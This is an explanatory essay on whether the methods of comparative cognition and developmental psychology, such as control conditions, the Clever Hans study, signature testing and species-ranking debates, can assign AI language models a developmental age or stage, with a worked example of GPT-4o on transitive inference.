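# Can the methods of comparative cognition place AI systems on a developmental scale?

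## What does it mean to give an AI system a developmental stage?

Researchers and companies often describe an AI system by the human age it seems to have reached, or by the animal it seems to match. Such a description puts the system on a developmental scale, which is any ordering of minds by how far they have developed, whether in years of age, stages or ranks among species. These placements do not agree. *CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an age of 20.0 years based on its answers to written questions. But in *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-5 scored below young children on simple picture puzzles, with 67 out of 100 compared with an average of 95 for three children aged six to seven.

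Companies use developmental comparisons to tell the public how fast their products improve. In June 2024 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, described GPT-3 as perhaps "toddler-level" and GPT-4 as more like a smart high-schooler, as Larsen (2024) reported in *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence*. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Their comparisons for GPT-3 differ by more than ten years of human development. Neither tied the comparison to a test, and Altman described only how the models felt to talk to.

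Critics of the technology use the same scale to make the opposite case. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can do. He also has a commercial interest, since his new company, with a reported $1 billion in seed money, is building a different kind of AI to understand the physical world.

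Designers of children's software may want an AI system to perform at a particular age, because a tutor that reasons and talks like an adult may be correct but hard for a young pupil to follow. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models could perform at a requested age between 6 and 16, using ten browser tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children. Asking for an age did not reliably work, because most models still performed the tasks as well as they could.

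Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) also give two scientific motives in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*: finding out what AI systems can and cannot do, so that people can improve them and use them safely, and studying them as a possible new class of cognitive system. In practice, the question affects how far to trust a system and how closely to supervise it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A buyer who hears that a system is "PhD-level" may reasonably assume that it can also follow a line across a page, even if it cannot.

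### Where the tests come from

Comparative cognition is the study of learning, memory and reasoning across species through controlled tests of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of western scrub jays, which hide food in many places and keep track of what they hid, where and when. When they return for it, they don't look for worms that have had time to spoil. Cuttlefish appear to keep similar track of their meals, although their lineage split from that of birds more than 550 million years ago. Developmental psychology similarly asks which abilities babies and children have, and when and how they acquire them.

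Both fields study subjects who cannot reliably explain themselves and whose minds may differ from the researcher's own. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives this as the reason to borrow the fields' methods for AI, and credits the idea to the developmental psychologist Michael Frank.

The best-known developmental scale for children is that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In his theory, children pass through four stages in the same order, though some reach them sooner than others. Within each stage, many abilities share one form of thinking. The ages and sample tasks here follow Wang and colleagues' account in *CogLM*.

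| Stage | Usual ages | A typical ability | A task that calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Birth to 2 | Object permanence: the understanding that things go on existing when out of sight | A cloth covers a ball on a table. Is the ball still there? |
| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | Letting one thing stand for another | Which object best represents love? (A rose) |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 12 | Conservation: knowing that a change of shape leaves some properties alone | Someone cuts a stone in two. What happens to the total mass? |
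| Formal operational | Over 12 | Reasoning from assumptions, even invented ones | Given made-up rules about which animal likes which, whom does Anna like? |

These versions are written because the test taker handles only text. Piaget hid things from infants and watched whether they searched, but a reader can answer the question about the ball and the cloth without having searched for anything.

### How a language model comes to be

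GPT-4 and GPT-5 are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training to follow instructions. A model that also takes images or video as input is a vision-language model. AI engineers also speak of "stages", but they mean the steps in building a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these steps.

Developers first collect and clean examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of them, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad information but is not specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers train the model on selected examples and reward answers that people prefer or, in areas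 such as mathematics and programming, that a checker can confirm. After release, they often keep adjusting the model without repeating the expensive pre-training.

Nothing in this process corresponds neatly to growing up. One could look for development within a single training run by comparing checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training, or one could compare small models with large ones. Murati and Altman instead compared successive releases. But GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are separate models in a product range, whereas a child is the same individual from birth to adulthood.

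A single release can also get different scores depending on how it is run. Many recent models do better with more computing time before they answer, and a company may add software that gives a model web access and other tools. A developmental age for "ChatGPT" means little unless we know which model was tested, how much computing time it had and which tools it could use.

### Four claims of rising strength

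Someone who says a model is "like a six-year-old" may be making any of four claims, and each stronger claim needs additional evidence.

The weakest claim is that the system passes a task. This requires only a record of the model and its settings, the exact instructions and the scoring rule, along with a result better than guessing would give. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a 388-question test of basic vision. They ran each model three times, averaged the results and by default chose the setting with the most reasoning. A different setting might give a different score, and each score would be true for its setting.

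Saying that the system has an ability goes further than saying that it passed a task, because an ability should carry over to other tasks that call for it. Researchers therefore have to vary the task and rule out other routes to the right answer. To rule these out, they use control conditions, which are versions of the task on which rival explanations of success predict different behaviour. In a case Mitchell describes, GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on most of a set of four analogy tests. One test it passed had problems of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then posed such problems in an invented alphabet, with some letters out of order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. That drop would be expected if the models relied on familiarity with the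 ordinary alphabet, whereas reasoning about order in general should have carried over to the new one with little loss.

An ability profile lists separate scores for separate abilities instead of adding them into one number. To claim one, a researcher needs good evidence for each ability and a common yardstick, since 60 per cent on an easy test is no better than 40 per cent on a hard one. The usual yardstick is how well people do. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 per cent on the vision test of Chen and colleagues, while Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8 per cent on a set of college-level questions from 30 disciplines. Adults score 94.1 per cent on the vision test, and its designers chose tasks that young children can solve. Without that comparison, the model scores might mean only that the vision test is harder. Chen and colleagues call this pattern an inverted profile, meaning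 that the model does well on tasks that take people years of education but poorly on tasks that small children can do.

The strongest claim is that the system is at a particular age or stage. This replaces its whole profile with one position, which needs justification. An age-equivalent score is the age at which the average child gets a given test score, and anyone with a table of children's results can look one up for any test taker whose score falls within the table's range. Suppose an average nine-year-old answers half the word problems and half the picture problems on a test, while a model answers all the word problems and none of the picture problems. If the two halves count equally, both get the same total and an age-equivalent score of nine. That score is a fair guide to how the child will do on either kind of problem, but it underestimates the model on word problems and overestimates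 it on picture problems.

A child's age is useful to know because children's abilities tend to develop together, so someone who knows that a child is nine can predict a good deal about what the child can do. Giving an AI model an age would be useful in the same way only if models' abilities also tended to develop together. Giving it a developmental stage would further require that those abilities share a form of thinking and appear in a fixed order.

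Published statements make different kinds of developmental claims. Murati predicted PhD-level intelligence only "for specific tasks", which is close to a claim about particular abilities. Altman's comparisons put each model as a whole at a level of education, and LeCun's comparison with a house cat ranks AI among species. The two benchmark results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 conflict only if a reader takes each as the age of a whole system. As scores, they are compatible because different models took different tests.

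### Three conditions for a valid placement

Saying that a machine is at the level of a six-year-old means that it has the abilities children have by six and lacks most of those they acquire later. A test score shows that it has the first set of abilities only if the test measures the same thing in the machine as in a child and the score is not a result of the machine having seen the test before. Placing the machine at a stage also requires that the abilities have an order in machines.

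Psychologists use the word construct for an unobserved ability that a test is meant to measure, such as object permanence. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. For example, dogs did badly on a test of object permanence in which experimenters moved a reward inside a container, but the container itself was distracting them. Their low scores were therefore poor evidence about object permanence, and later studies with other measures suggest that dogs have it.

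Voudouris and colleagues see the same danger with language models and arithmetic. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. A sum like 100100100 + 999999 is then split into awkward pieces, and the model performs much better once researchers reduce that problem. Success can also mislead, because a machine may reach the right answer by means that people lack, such as vast memory. Mitchell points out that, for this reason, evidence that a test is valid for people does not establish that it is valid for a machine.

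Contamination is the presence of test items, or close descriptions of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on a textbook page about the ball and the cloth could give the right answer by repeating the page. Infants cannot have read about the test, but contamination is hard to rule out for a model that learned from examples across the internet. Outsiders can seldom check, because the public knows little about how developers make the most advanced models. The training text also does not have to match the wording of the test. Mitchell cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for cases in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data.

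Whether a model has already seen the test items is a separate question from the test's general validity, because that depends on the model's training history as well as on the test. A test may work well for one model and fail for a later one if someone posts the items online before the second is trained.

In the strict sense, a developmental order is fixed, so no individual has a later ability without the earlier ones. If object permanence comes before conservation in a fixed order, no child knows that a cut stone keeps its mass and yet believes that a covered ball has gone. Assigning an age requires only a typical order, with some exceptions. If a machine acquired its abilities in a different order, or in no particular order, giving it an age of six would not place it on the scale. It would be above the level of a six-year-old in some abilities and below it in others, and an average would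 not describe either set of abilities.

Evidence about children cannot establish the order in which language models acquire abilities. A child spends years looking at things and handling them before learning to read, whereas a language model begins with text. One model's scores, on any number of tests, show which abilities it has but not which came first. To establish the order, researchers need to compare many models or many checkpoints of the same one.

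## How do animal researchers infer an ability from behaviour?

Researchers observe a behaviour, list the explanations that would fit it, and build a control condition to tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. The crows may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may simply drop nuts from a height, a habit that could be older than cars. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but if the crows rely on cars, they should drop more nuts when one is approaching than when the road is empty. Researchers also have to allow for other influences, such as the season and the distance to the nearest nut tree.

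Anything from a narrow habit to a general ability could explain a single act. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation* describes a toddler who, after the COVID-19 pandemic, treated box-shaped objects as hand-sanitiser dispensers. Researchers therefore learn more by changing the setting than by watching the same act again.

This is reasoning by elimination, so it depends on researchers listing the right rival explanations. If nobody thinks of the true explanation, no control condition will test for it.

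### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic, read, tell the date and recognise musical notes. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, or another questioner asked him a question, Hans tapped out the answer with his right forefoot. The obvious alternative explanation was a trick. In September 1904 the psychologist Carl Stumpf announced that he and his fellow investigators had found no deliberate signals and no known kind of involuntary signal. Many people concluded that the horse could think, although the investigators had not ruled out an unknown kind of involuntary signal.

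Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes tests of whether a horse could read numbers and add. If Hans could read numbers, he should have done equally well whether or not the questioner knew the number on the card. He was right in 98 per cent of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8 per cent of 49 when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or stubbornness could not explain the difference.

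Hans was evidently getting help from the questioner, so Pfungst next tried to find out which sense the horse was using. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 6 per cent of the tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89 per cent of those in which he could. An earlier set of blinders had been too small. In 39 of 108 tests with them, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans was right in 72 per cent of those 39. Von Osten counted such doubtful cases as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it look as though the horse did not need to see anyone. A control condition has to remove the cue completely, or its results can support the wrong explanation.

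The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. The signal worked even when the questioner's back was turned, so Hans didn't need to read faces, though retellings often say he did. When Pfungst asked for 13 but deliberately stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's role, tapping while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two of them made the same kind of movement, nearly always without knowing it.

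The signal also explained details that admirers had taken for signs of thought. Questioners leaned further forward when the answer was a large number, and the deeper lean made Hans tap faster, as if he knew he had a long way to go. The jerk often came a moment too early or too late, so his answer was wrong by one and he seemed to have lost count.

Researchers today usually guard against cueing by keeping the experimenter from knowing the correct answer. In *Garrano Horses Perceive Letters of the Alphabet on a Touchscreen System*, a computer chose the side on which each letter appeared, and the experimenter stood where she could not see the screen. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies still passed peer review without proper controls for cueing, more than a century after Clever Hans.

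### Right answers by other routes

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Animals can find shortcuts in the test materials as well as in people's behaviour. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, collects several cases. In a 1967 study by Donald Farrer, chimpanzees saw a sample picture and then, after a short delay, had to pick the same picture from several choices. They were soon right more than 90 per cent of the time. Further control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation, instead of looking for the matching picture as a person would.

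Their scores alone could not have shown this, because the 17 rules and the general rule give the same answers on familiar problems and differ only on new ones. An animal can apply "pick the one that matches" to a picture it has never seen, but a memorised list would not include that picture.

Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace faced a harder version of the problem when they studied number in macaques in 2000. A monkey can tell a card with two spots from a card with five without any sense of number, since five spots of the same size cover more of the card. The researchers kept the total area of the spots constant, but this made the spots on the five-spot card smaller, and the monkey could go by their size. So they also varied the size of the spots more or less at random. They used seven sets of pictures in all, each to block a different way of succeeding without number.

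Pigeons can solve the same task in different ways. In a 2008 study, Bodily, Katz and Wright gave them a matching task and changed only the number of pictures. With a small set, such as 24 pictures, the birds memorised the answers. With larger sets, of up to 768, they used the general rule. A researcher who had tried only the small set might have wrongly concluded that pigeons cannot learn the rule, because the birds could solve the task without it.

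Rival explanations may also come from other laboratories, years later. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes one such dispute about infants. In 2007 researchers showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the babies then nearly always reached for the helper. The researchers ran controls for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. They varied which scene included the bounce, and the babies tended to choose the character from that scene. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies chose each character about half the time. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal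 harder to recognise. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

In a survey of 210 animal researchers, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about four in five disagreed that the field already does enough replications. A failed replication is also hard to interpret, because researchers can always attribute it to some difference from the original set-up. Sometimes that explanation is right, but because it is always available, mistaken claims are hard to dismiss.

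### When two explanations still fit

Controls sometimes fail to rule out all but one explanation. The best-known rule for such cases is Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, a researcher should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale could explain it. The lower explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect two events or repeats whatever has brought it a reward. The bread and carrots Hans got for stopping at the jerk of a head were enough to keep him doing it.

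Morgan's canon also contains a scale, but it ranks mental processes rather than animals. Many philosophers reject the canon partly because of this scale. Calling a process "lower" may mean that it is unconscious, sensory rather than conceptual, or associative, and these criteria can rank the same processes differently.

A preference for simplicity does not settle the matter either. Researchers have long argued over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know, or have merely learned rules about how others behave. Each rule is simple, but Michael Tomasello and Josep Call point out that the rule-based account needs a new rule for every new experiment, whereas a single ability would explain all the results. An explanation that anyone can extend after each result is also hard to test, because it never predicts a result in advance. A critic of AI would face the same problem if they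 explained every success by saying that the model must have memorised something similar, without saying beforehand what it had memorised and where it should therefore fail.

Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich argue that Morgan's reason was evolutionary rather than an appeal to simplicity. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so they should be rarer in nature. That is a sensible starting assumption about an unfamiliar animal, but it gives little guidance about a language model, which did not evolve that way. Even for animals, the assumption can become circular. If researchers attribute every ambiguous case to associative learning, it will look more widespread than the evidence shows.

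Researchers can also set the standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human ability. If an ape had to reason without error to count as reasoning, most people would not count either. Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist who is wary of generous claims about animals, points out that much human behaviour also comes from simple, unconscious processes. One remedy is to give people and apes the same task, with the same materials, and compare their performance.

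People also tend to make the opposite error. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and nearly all the viewers described it in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. Since bias can push a researcher in either direction, a general rule favouring "lower" or "higher" explanations is a poor substitute for a test that distinguishes between them.

### Signature testing

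In 2022 Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos, Rachael Brown and Colin Allen argued that their field pays too much attention to whether an animal passes a test, because too many explanations can account for a pass. They proposed signature testing, in which researchers try to explain the whole pattern of performance, including errors, limits and biases. A signature is any part of that pattern that narrows down the possible explanations, and some signatures narrow them far more than others.

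Pfungst's work on Hans was somewhat like this. An ability to count might explain the horse's correct answers, but not why he tapped faster when a person leaned over.

A signature can also support a claim. Peter Battaglia and colleagues built a computer model of how people judge physical scenes, such as whether a tower of blocks will fall. It works somewhat like the physics software in a video game, with approximations and some uncertainty. The model reproduced people's illusions and biases as well as their correct judgements. These shared errors make it better evidence of how people judge scenes than a model that was always right would be.

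### Proposals for testing AI

Several researchers want to use these methods on AI systems. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the published version of their earlier comment, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz start from what they call the cognition thesis, the view that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if the parts are suitably arranged. Whether it has arisen in a given machine is then a question for experiment. They want researchers to guard equally against underestimating a system, as with dogs that followed the container and not the hidden reward, and overestimating it. As an example of overestimation, they cite neural networks that sometimes recognise objects in photographs more accurately than people do. These networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture, so their accuracy can collapse when someone alters a picture in ways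 that no person would notice.

Rane and colleagues offer five principles and Melanie Mitchell offers six, and their lists largely agree. Mitchell presented hers in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a December 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and later in an article for AI Magazine (2026).

| Rane and colleagues | Mitchell |
|---|---|
| Design control conditions with an adversarial attitude | Doubt every hypothesis, your own included, and run controls |
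| Check that the result survives changes in the materials | Make new variations of the test items |
| Study the kinds of failure | Analyse errors and take negative results seriously |
| Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about mechanism | Be curious about the mechanism |
| Meet the organism where it is | Separate competence from performance |
| No separate principle | Watch for your own tendency to see human traits |

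Rane and colleagues borrow the word "functional" from animal research to describe behaviour without making a claim about its mechanism. Adult meerkats injure prey before giving it to young pups, and do so less as the pups grow. This looks like teaching, but most definitions of teaching require the teacher to have some idea of what the pupil knows, and nobody has shown that meerkats do. Researchers therefore call it "functional" teaching. Similarly, a language model that passes tests about other people's beliefs could be said to have a "functional" theory of mind, even if we don't know how it passes them.

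Competence is the ability itself, and performance is what the test taker shows. An infant might know that a toy is still under a cloth but be unable to plan the movements needed to get it. A test taker can also perform well without the ability being tested. Mitchell's group found that models often solved visual puzzles using rules that the puzzles' designers had not intended.

Errors can be equally informative in AI. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was a sequence of words that rarely occurs in training text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. This pattern is characteristic of a system that learned by predicting text. A person following the instructions would have no obvious reason to show it.

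Mitchell thinks AI research needs different habits as much as it needs better tests. The dispute about the babies and the bouncing puppet took 17 years and several teams. AI conferences tend to dismiss that kind of follow-up as incremental, and people who report negative results hear that the next model will make those results irrelevant. Models do improve quickly, so this objection is partly fair, but a newer model's higher score does not show how either model got its answers.

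### A worked example: transitive inference

Rane and colleagues tried out their principles on transitive inference. An animal that makes this inference can work out that A is bigger than C from knowing that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, without comparing A and C directly. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* reports that researchers have tested animals from primates to birds and insects on such tasks, and that most pass.

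The researchers tested only GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It solved every short problem correctly. In the first main experiment, they gave it a prompt with six comparisons that linked seven items in a chain, then asked it about every possible pair. The items were animal names in their true order of size, animal names in reverse order, or random strings of eight characters. The comparisons used either the words "bigger than" or the sign ">", which made six conditions in all. If the model was applying a general rule, these changes should not have mattered much.

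In the second experiment they removed the comparison words and trained the model roughly as one would train a pigeon. They put seven unrelated words in a hidden order from A to G. On each trial GPT-4o saw two neighbouring words, chose one, and received the message "correct" or "incorrect". A was right against B, B against C, and so on. The model had ten trials on each of the six pairs and learned each pair within three to five. It then had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. The researchers left A and G out of this test because A had always been right and G always wrong, so a model could have chosen correctly by remembering that alone. Each of the other words had been right against one neighbour and wrong against the other. The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times with the words rearranged.

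| Task for GPT-4o | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems (A or C? B or D?) | 100% | 0 points |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% | 4 points |
| Seven random strings | 92% | 9 points |
| Seven animals in reverse order of size | 78% | 20 points |
| Seven words learned from feedback alone | 40% | 50 points |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers treat the last result as roughly chance. They conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make transitive inferences. Its success did depend heavily on the wording and the items. For instance, the reversed list contradicted what the model had presumably learned about animal sizes, and its accuracy fell by 19 points.

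The 40 per cent is harder to interpret. The feedback indicated which word GPT-4o should choose from each pair, but not that the words formed a ranking. Pairwise choices need not form one. In rock, paper, scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, but scissors do not beat rock. A model that did not assume an order would have no reason to prefer B to F, even if it could reason well about orders. One could test this explanation by telling the model that the words are ranked and repeating the trials. If its accuracy rose well above chance, that would show that it had the ability but had not assumed an order in the original trials.

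The pattern of errors provides evidence that the scores do not. People, pigeons and macaques do better when the two items are further apart in the chain, so B against F is easier than B against D, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. GPT-4o showed this effect in all six conditions of the first experiment and also made more mistakes on neighbouring pairs from the middle of the list, as people and animals do. By the standards of signature testing, this is a real similarity. It reveals little about mechanism, though, because researchers have modelled transitive choices both as associative learning and as the use of rules.

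That dispute is still open for animals too. Allen (2006) notes that associative accounts have come to fit the standard five-item laboratory task well. It is unclear whether they also explain how a monkey keeps track of rank in a group of dozens. So even a perfect score on the animal version would not have shown whether GPT-4o was reasoning.

### Do these methods suit a system made of language?

One objection to using these methods on language models is that researchers developed them for subjects that cannot talk. A language model learns from text, depends on it, and uses far more data and computing power than any animal could. On this view, it is too unlike a biological mind for a useful comparison, and taking away its language is an odd way to find out what it can do.

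Rane and colleagues reply that animal researchers already study minds as different as those of wasps and apes, and have found practices that work for all of them. They also think language is part of the problem, because GPT-4o can explain transitive inference persuasively but may only be repeating the kind of thing people write about it. A task that uses little language helps to test whether a model grasps the principle or just talks about it fluently. The researchers concede that the methods may reveal less about models than they hope.

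Their reply works better for the general method than for particular tasks. Anyone can list rival explanations and build controls, whether the subject is a horse or a computer program. The trial-and-error task is more doubtful because it nearly breaks their own rule about meeting the organism where it is. They write that nobody should judge a fish by its ability to ride a bicycle, and inferring an order from 60 verdicts alone may suit a language model just as badly. The model's failure on that task is weaker evidence than its lower accuracy on the reversed list, where it still had language to work with.

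GPT-4o failed a kind of test that insects pass. That doesn't put it below a wasp, since the same model was right 92 per cent of the time about random strings once the prompt stated the comparisons. The experiments support a narrower claim about how one system did on one ability under given conditions and, with enough controls, how it did it. Pfungst established that Hans, a horse, could not count, and also that he reacted to head movements that attentive onlookers missed. The method provides no way to combine these findings into a rank for the horse.

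## Can species be ranked on one scale of cognition?

For much of the twentieth century, many comparative psychologists assumed that species could be ranked on one scale of cognition. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who arranged nature in a graded series from lifeless things through plants and animals to people. Later writers called this the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. Biologists gave up the ladder after Darwin, whose theory has species branching from common ancestors, but psychologists were slower to do so. In 1958 Harry Harlow, known for his work on learning in monkeys, still expected animals' success on learning problems to roughly follow their place on a "phylogenetic scale" from lower to higher species.

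### Fish-like and rat-like

The early experiments only weakly supported this expectation. Edward Thorndike, who brought the study of animal intelligence into the laboratory, compared fishes, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys on similar tasks. Monkeys seemed to learn more than cats, and faster, but all the animals seemed to learn in much the same way. Thorndike suggested that the underlying process might be the same in every species. Psychologists who agreed had little reason to study many species, and most of them studied the laboratory rat.

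The psychologist M. E. Bitterman thought nobody had properly tested Thorndike's view. In *The Evolution of Intelligence* (1965), he argued that species differ in kind as well as degree. Counting errors could not show a difference in kind, because a slow learner and a fast one may learn in the same way. He therefore asked whether the same change in conditions had the same effect on different animals.

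One of Bitterman's tasks was habit reversal. An animal learns that one of two choices brings food. The experimenter then rewards the other choice instead, waits for the animal to adjust, and switches again, many times over. Rats almost always adjusted faster with repeated switches, but Bitterman's goldfish did not.

The other task was probability learning. Suppose red brings food on a random 70 per cent of trials and green on the remaining 30 per cent. An animal that always chooses red will be right 70 per cent of the time, while one that chooses red on a random 70 per cent of trials will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, reported that goldfish typically did the latter, and that when the ratio changed to 50:50, their choices changed to match. Rats and monkeys tended to stick with the better colour or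 follow another system, such as choosing whichever colour had brought food last time.

Bitterman gave both tasks in a spatial version, where the animal chose between places, and a visual version, where it chose between visual cues such as colours. He then classified each result as rat-like or fish-like. The table follows Macphail's summary in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987).

| Animal | Reversal, spatial | Probability, spatial | Reversal, visual | Probability, visual |
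|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like |
| Rat | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like |
| Pigeon | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like | Fish-like |
| Turtle | Rat-like | Rat-like | Fish-like | Fish-like |
| Fish | Fish-like | Fish-like | Fish-like | Fish-like |

The turtle has no single place on a scale of species, even though these results look like a ladder and Bitterman wrote of new ways of adjusting that appear "as we ascend the phyletic scale". Turtles behaved like fish when tested with colours and like rats when tested with places. Other tests group the species differently. When food stops coming, rats give up sooner if they are used to large rewards than to small ones. Pigeons appear to do the same, while goldfish and turtles hold out longer after large rewards. Pigeons therefore belong with rats on that test, although they belong with fish on visual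 probability learning.

A single ranking could still fit these results, because the boundary moves but the order of the species never reverses. It would be harder to defend if one species beat another on one task and lost to it on the next, because no single order could fit both results.

### A tree has no rungs

In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the idea of ranking species on a ladder, using Bitterman's work as an example. They argued that living species are the tips of a branching tree. Rats did not descend from turtles, or turtles from goldfish, and the goldfish's ancestors have been evolving for just as long as the rat's since the two lineages split. A series of living animals from fish to monkey is therefore not an evolutionary sequence, and a rat is no higher than a goldfish in evolutionary terms.

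Bitterman replied that researchers can still use the tree to infer history. If two living species share a way of learning, their common ancestor probably had it too, unless each species evolved it separately. He also thought the branches could sensibly be ordered by how recently each species shared an ancestor with humans. That is a fair defence of comparing goldfish with rats. But this order measures kinship with humans, not mental ability, and a computer program has no place in it because it shares no ancestor with anything on the tree.

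Other psychologists, including Gilbert Gottlieb, proposed ranking animals without treating the ranking as a line of descent. They would rank species by grade, a level of ability that unrelated species can reach independently, as birds and bats both evolved flight. This kind of progressive evolution is called anagenesis. Campbell and Hodos answered in 1991 that evolutionary scientists did not agree on what the term meant.

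Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defended ranking species. He argued that progress can mean increasing complexity, which can be measured by counting the different kinds of parts in an organism. For behaviour, he preferred the psychologist T. C. Schneirla's ranking of animals by how flexible their behaviour is. It had five levels with all primates at the top, and Greenberg divided the top level into primates without language, apes that had learned some language, and humans. He admitted that the criteria for grades are partly subjective, but pointed out that comparisons between distantly related species are still useful. For instance, tests on rodents can give a good indication of whether a substance will poison people.

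The rodent example is a good reason to compare distant species, but it does little to support his case, because toxicologists can use rats without deciding whether a rat ranks above a fish. And a scheme that divides its top level by language is bound to put humans first, though dividing that level by memory for hidden food might have put a jay there instead.

Macphail argued that for grades to work, intelligence must have grown in every lineage by adding new mechanisms to old ones, with each new mechanism depending on all the earlier ones. We could then call one species more advanced than another, however distantly related they were. Developmental stages in children require the same kind of fixed order. But if two species became good at solving problems in different ways, solving more problems would not put one of them at a later point in the same sequence.

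### Failure for the wrong reasons

Macphail also pointed out that, even if everyone agreed on the grades, an animal might fail a test for reasons other than limited cognitive ability. It may not much want the reward, may not see the materials well, or may lack the hands the task requires. Researchers also can't ensure that a rat and a goldfish are equally hungry, because there is no common measure of hunger.

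Bitterman's remedy was to vary such conditions and see whether the result changed. Rats keep responding longer after food stops if they previously received it on only some trials. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, instead kept responding longer if they had received food on every trial. They did so whether moderately or very hungry, so a difference in hunger probably doesn't explain the contrast. But a researcher would have to repeat this test for every other condition that might matter, and for combinations of them, which is so laborious that few have tried.

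A dispute about how animals react to smaller rewards shows the danger of skipping that work. In 1942 Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets, then cut the reward to 16. The rats slowed until they were running slower than rats that had never received more than 16. Goldfish whose reward dropped from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations about rewards and that goldfish only connect a stimulus with a response.

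Bitterman later helped to overturn this. Goldfish learned to nose a target for food, and each target had a white line on a coloured background, such as a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. Some of the fish then learned which line brought food, and after that which colour did. They learned the colours faster if the rewarded colour was the one they had originally seen with the rewarded line. The fish had evidently linked the colour with the line, although Bitterman had said they could not link one stimulus with another. Other researchers found that rats do not always show disappointment either. When the reward in the alley changed from strong sugar solution to weak, the rats did not run more slowly than the comparison group.

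After surveying the research on vertebrates, Macphail concluded in 1982 that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among nonhuman species. He proposed that psychologists assume there is none until someone demonstrates one, and he attributed humans' superior intelligence to language.

Macphail's argument is much better as a warning against ranking species than as evidence that fish and apes are equally intelligent. A defender can always blame a difference between species on some untested condition, just as a defender of a finding can blame one for a failed replication. Macphail's idea of intelligence also leaves out special talents. If a songbird and another bird did equally well on every laboratory problem, he would count them as equally intelligent, even though only one of them can learn a song. That may be a reasonable use of the word "intelligence", but a full description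 of what the two birds can do would have to include song learning.

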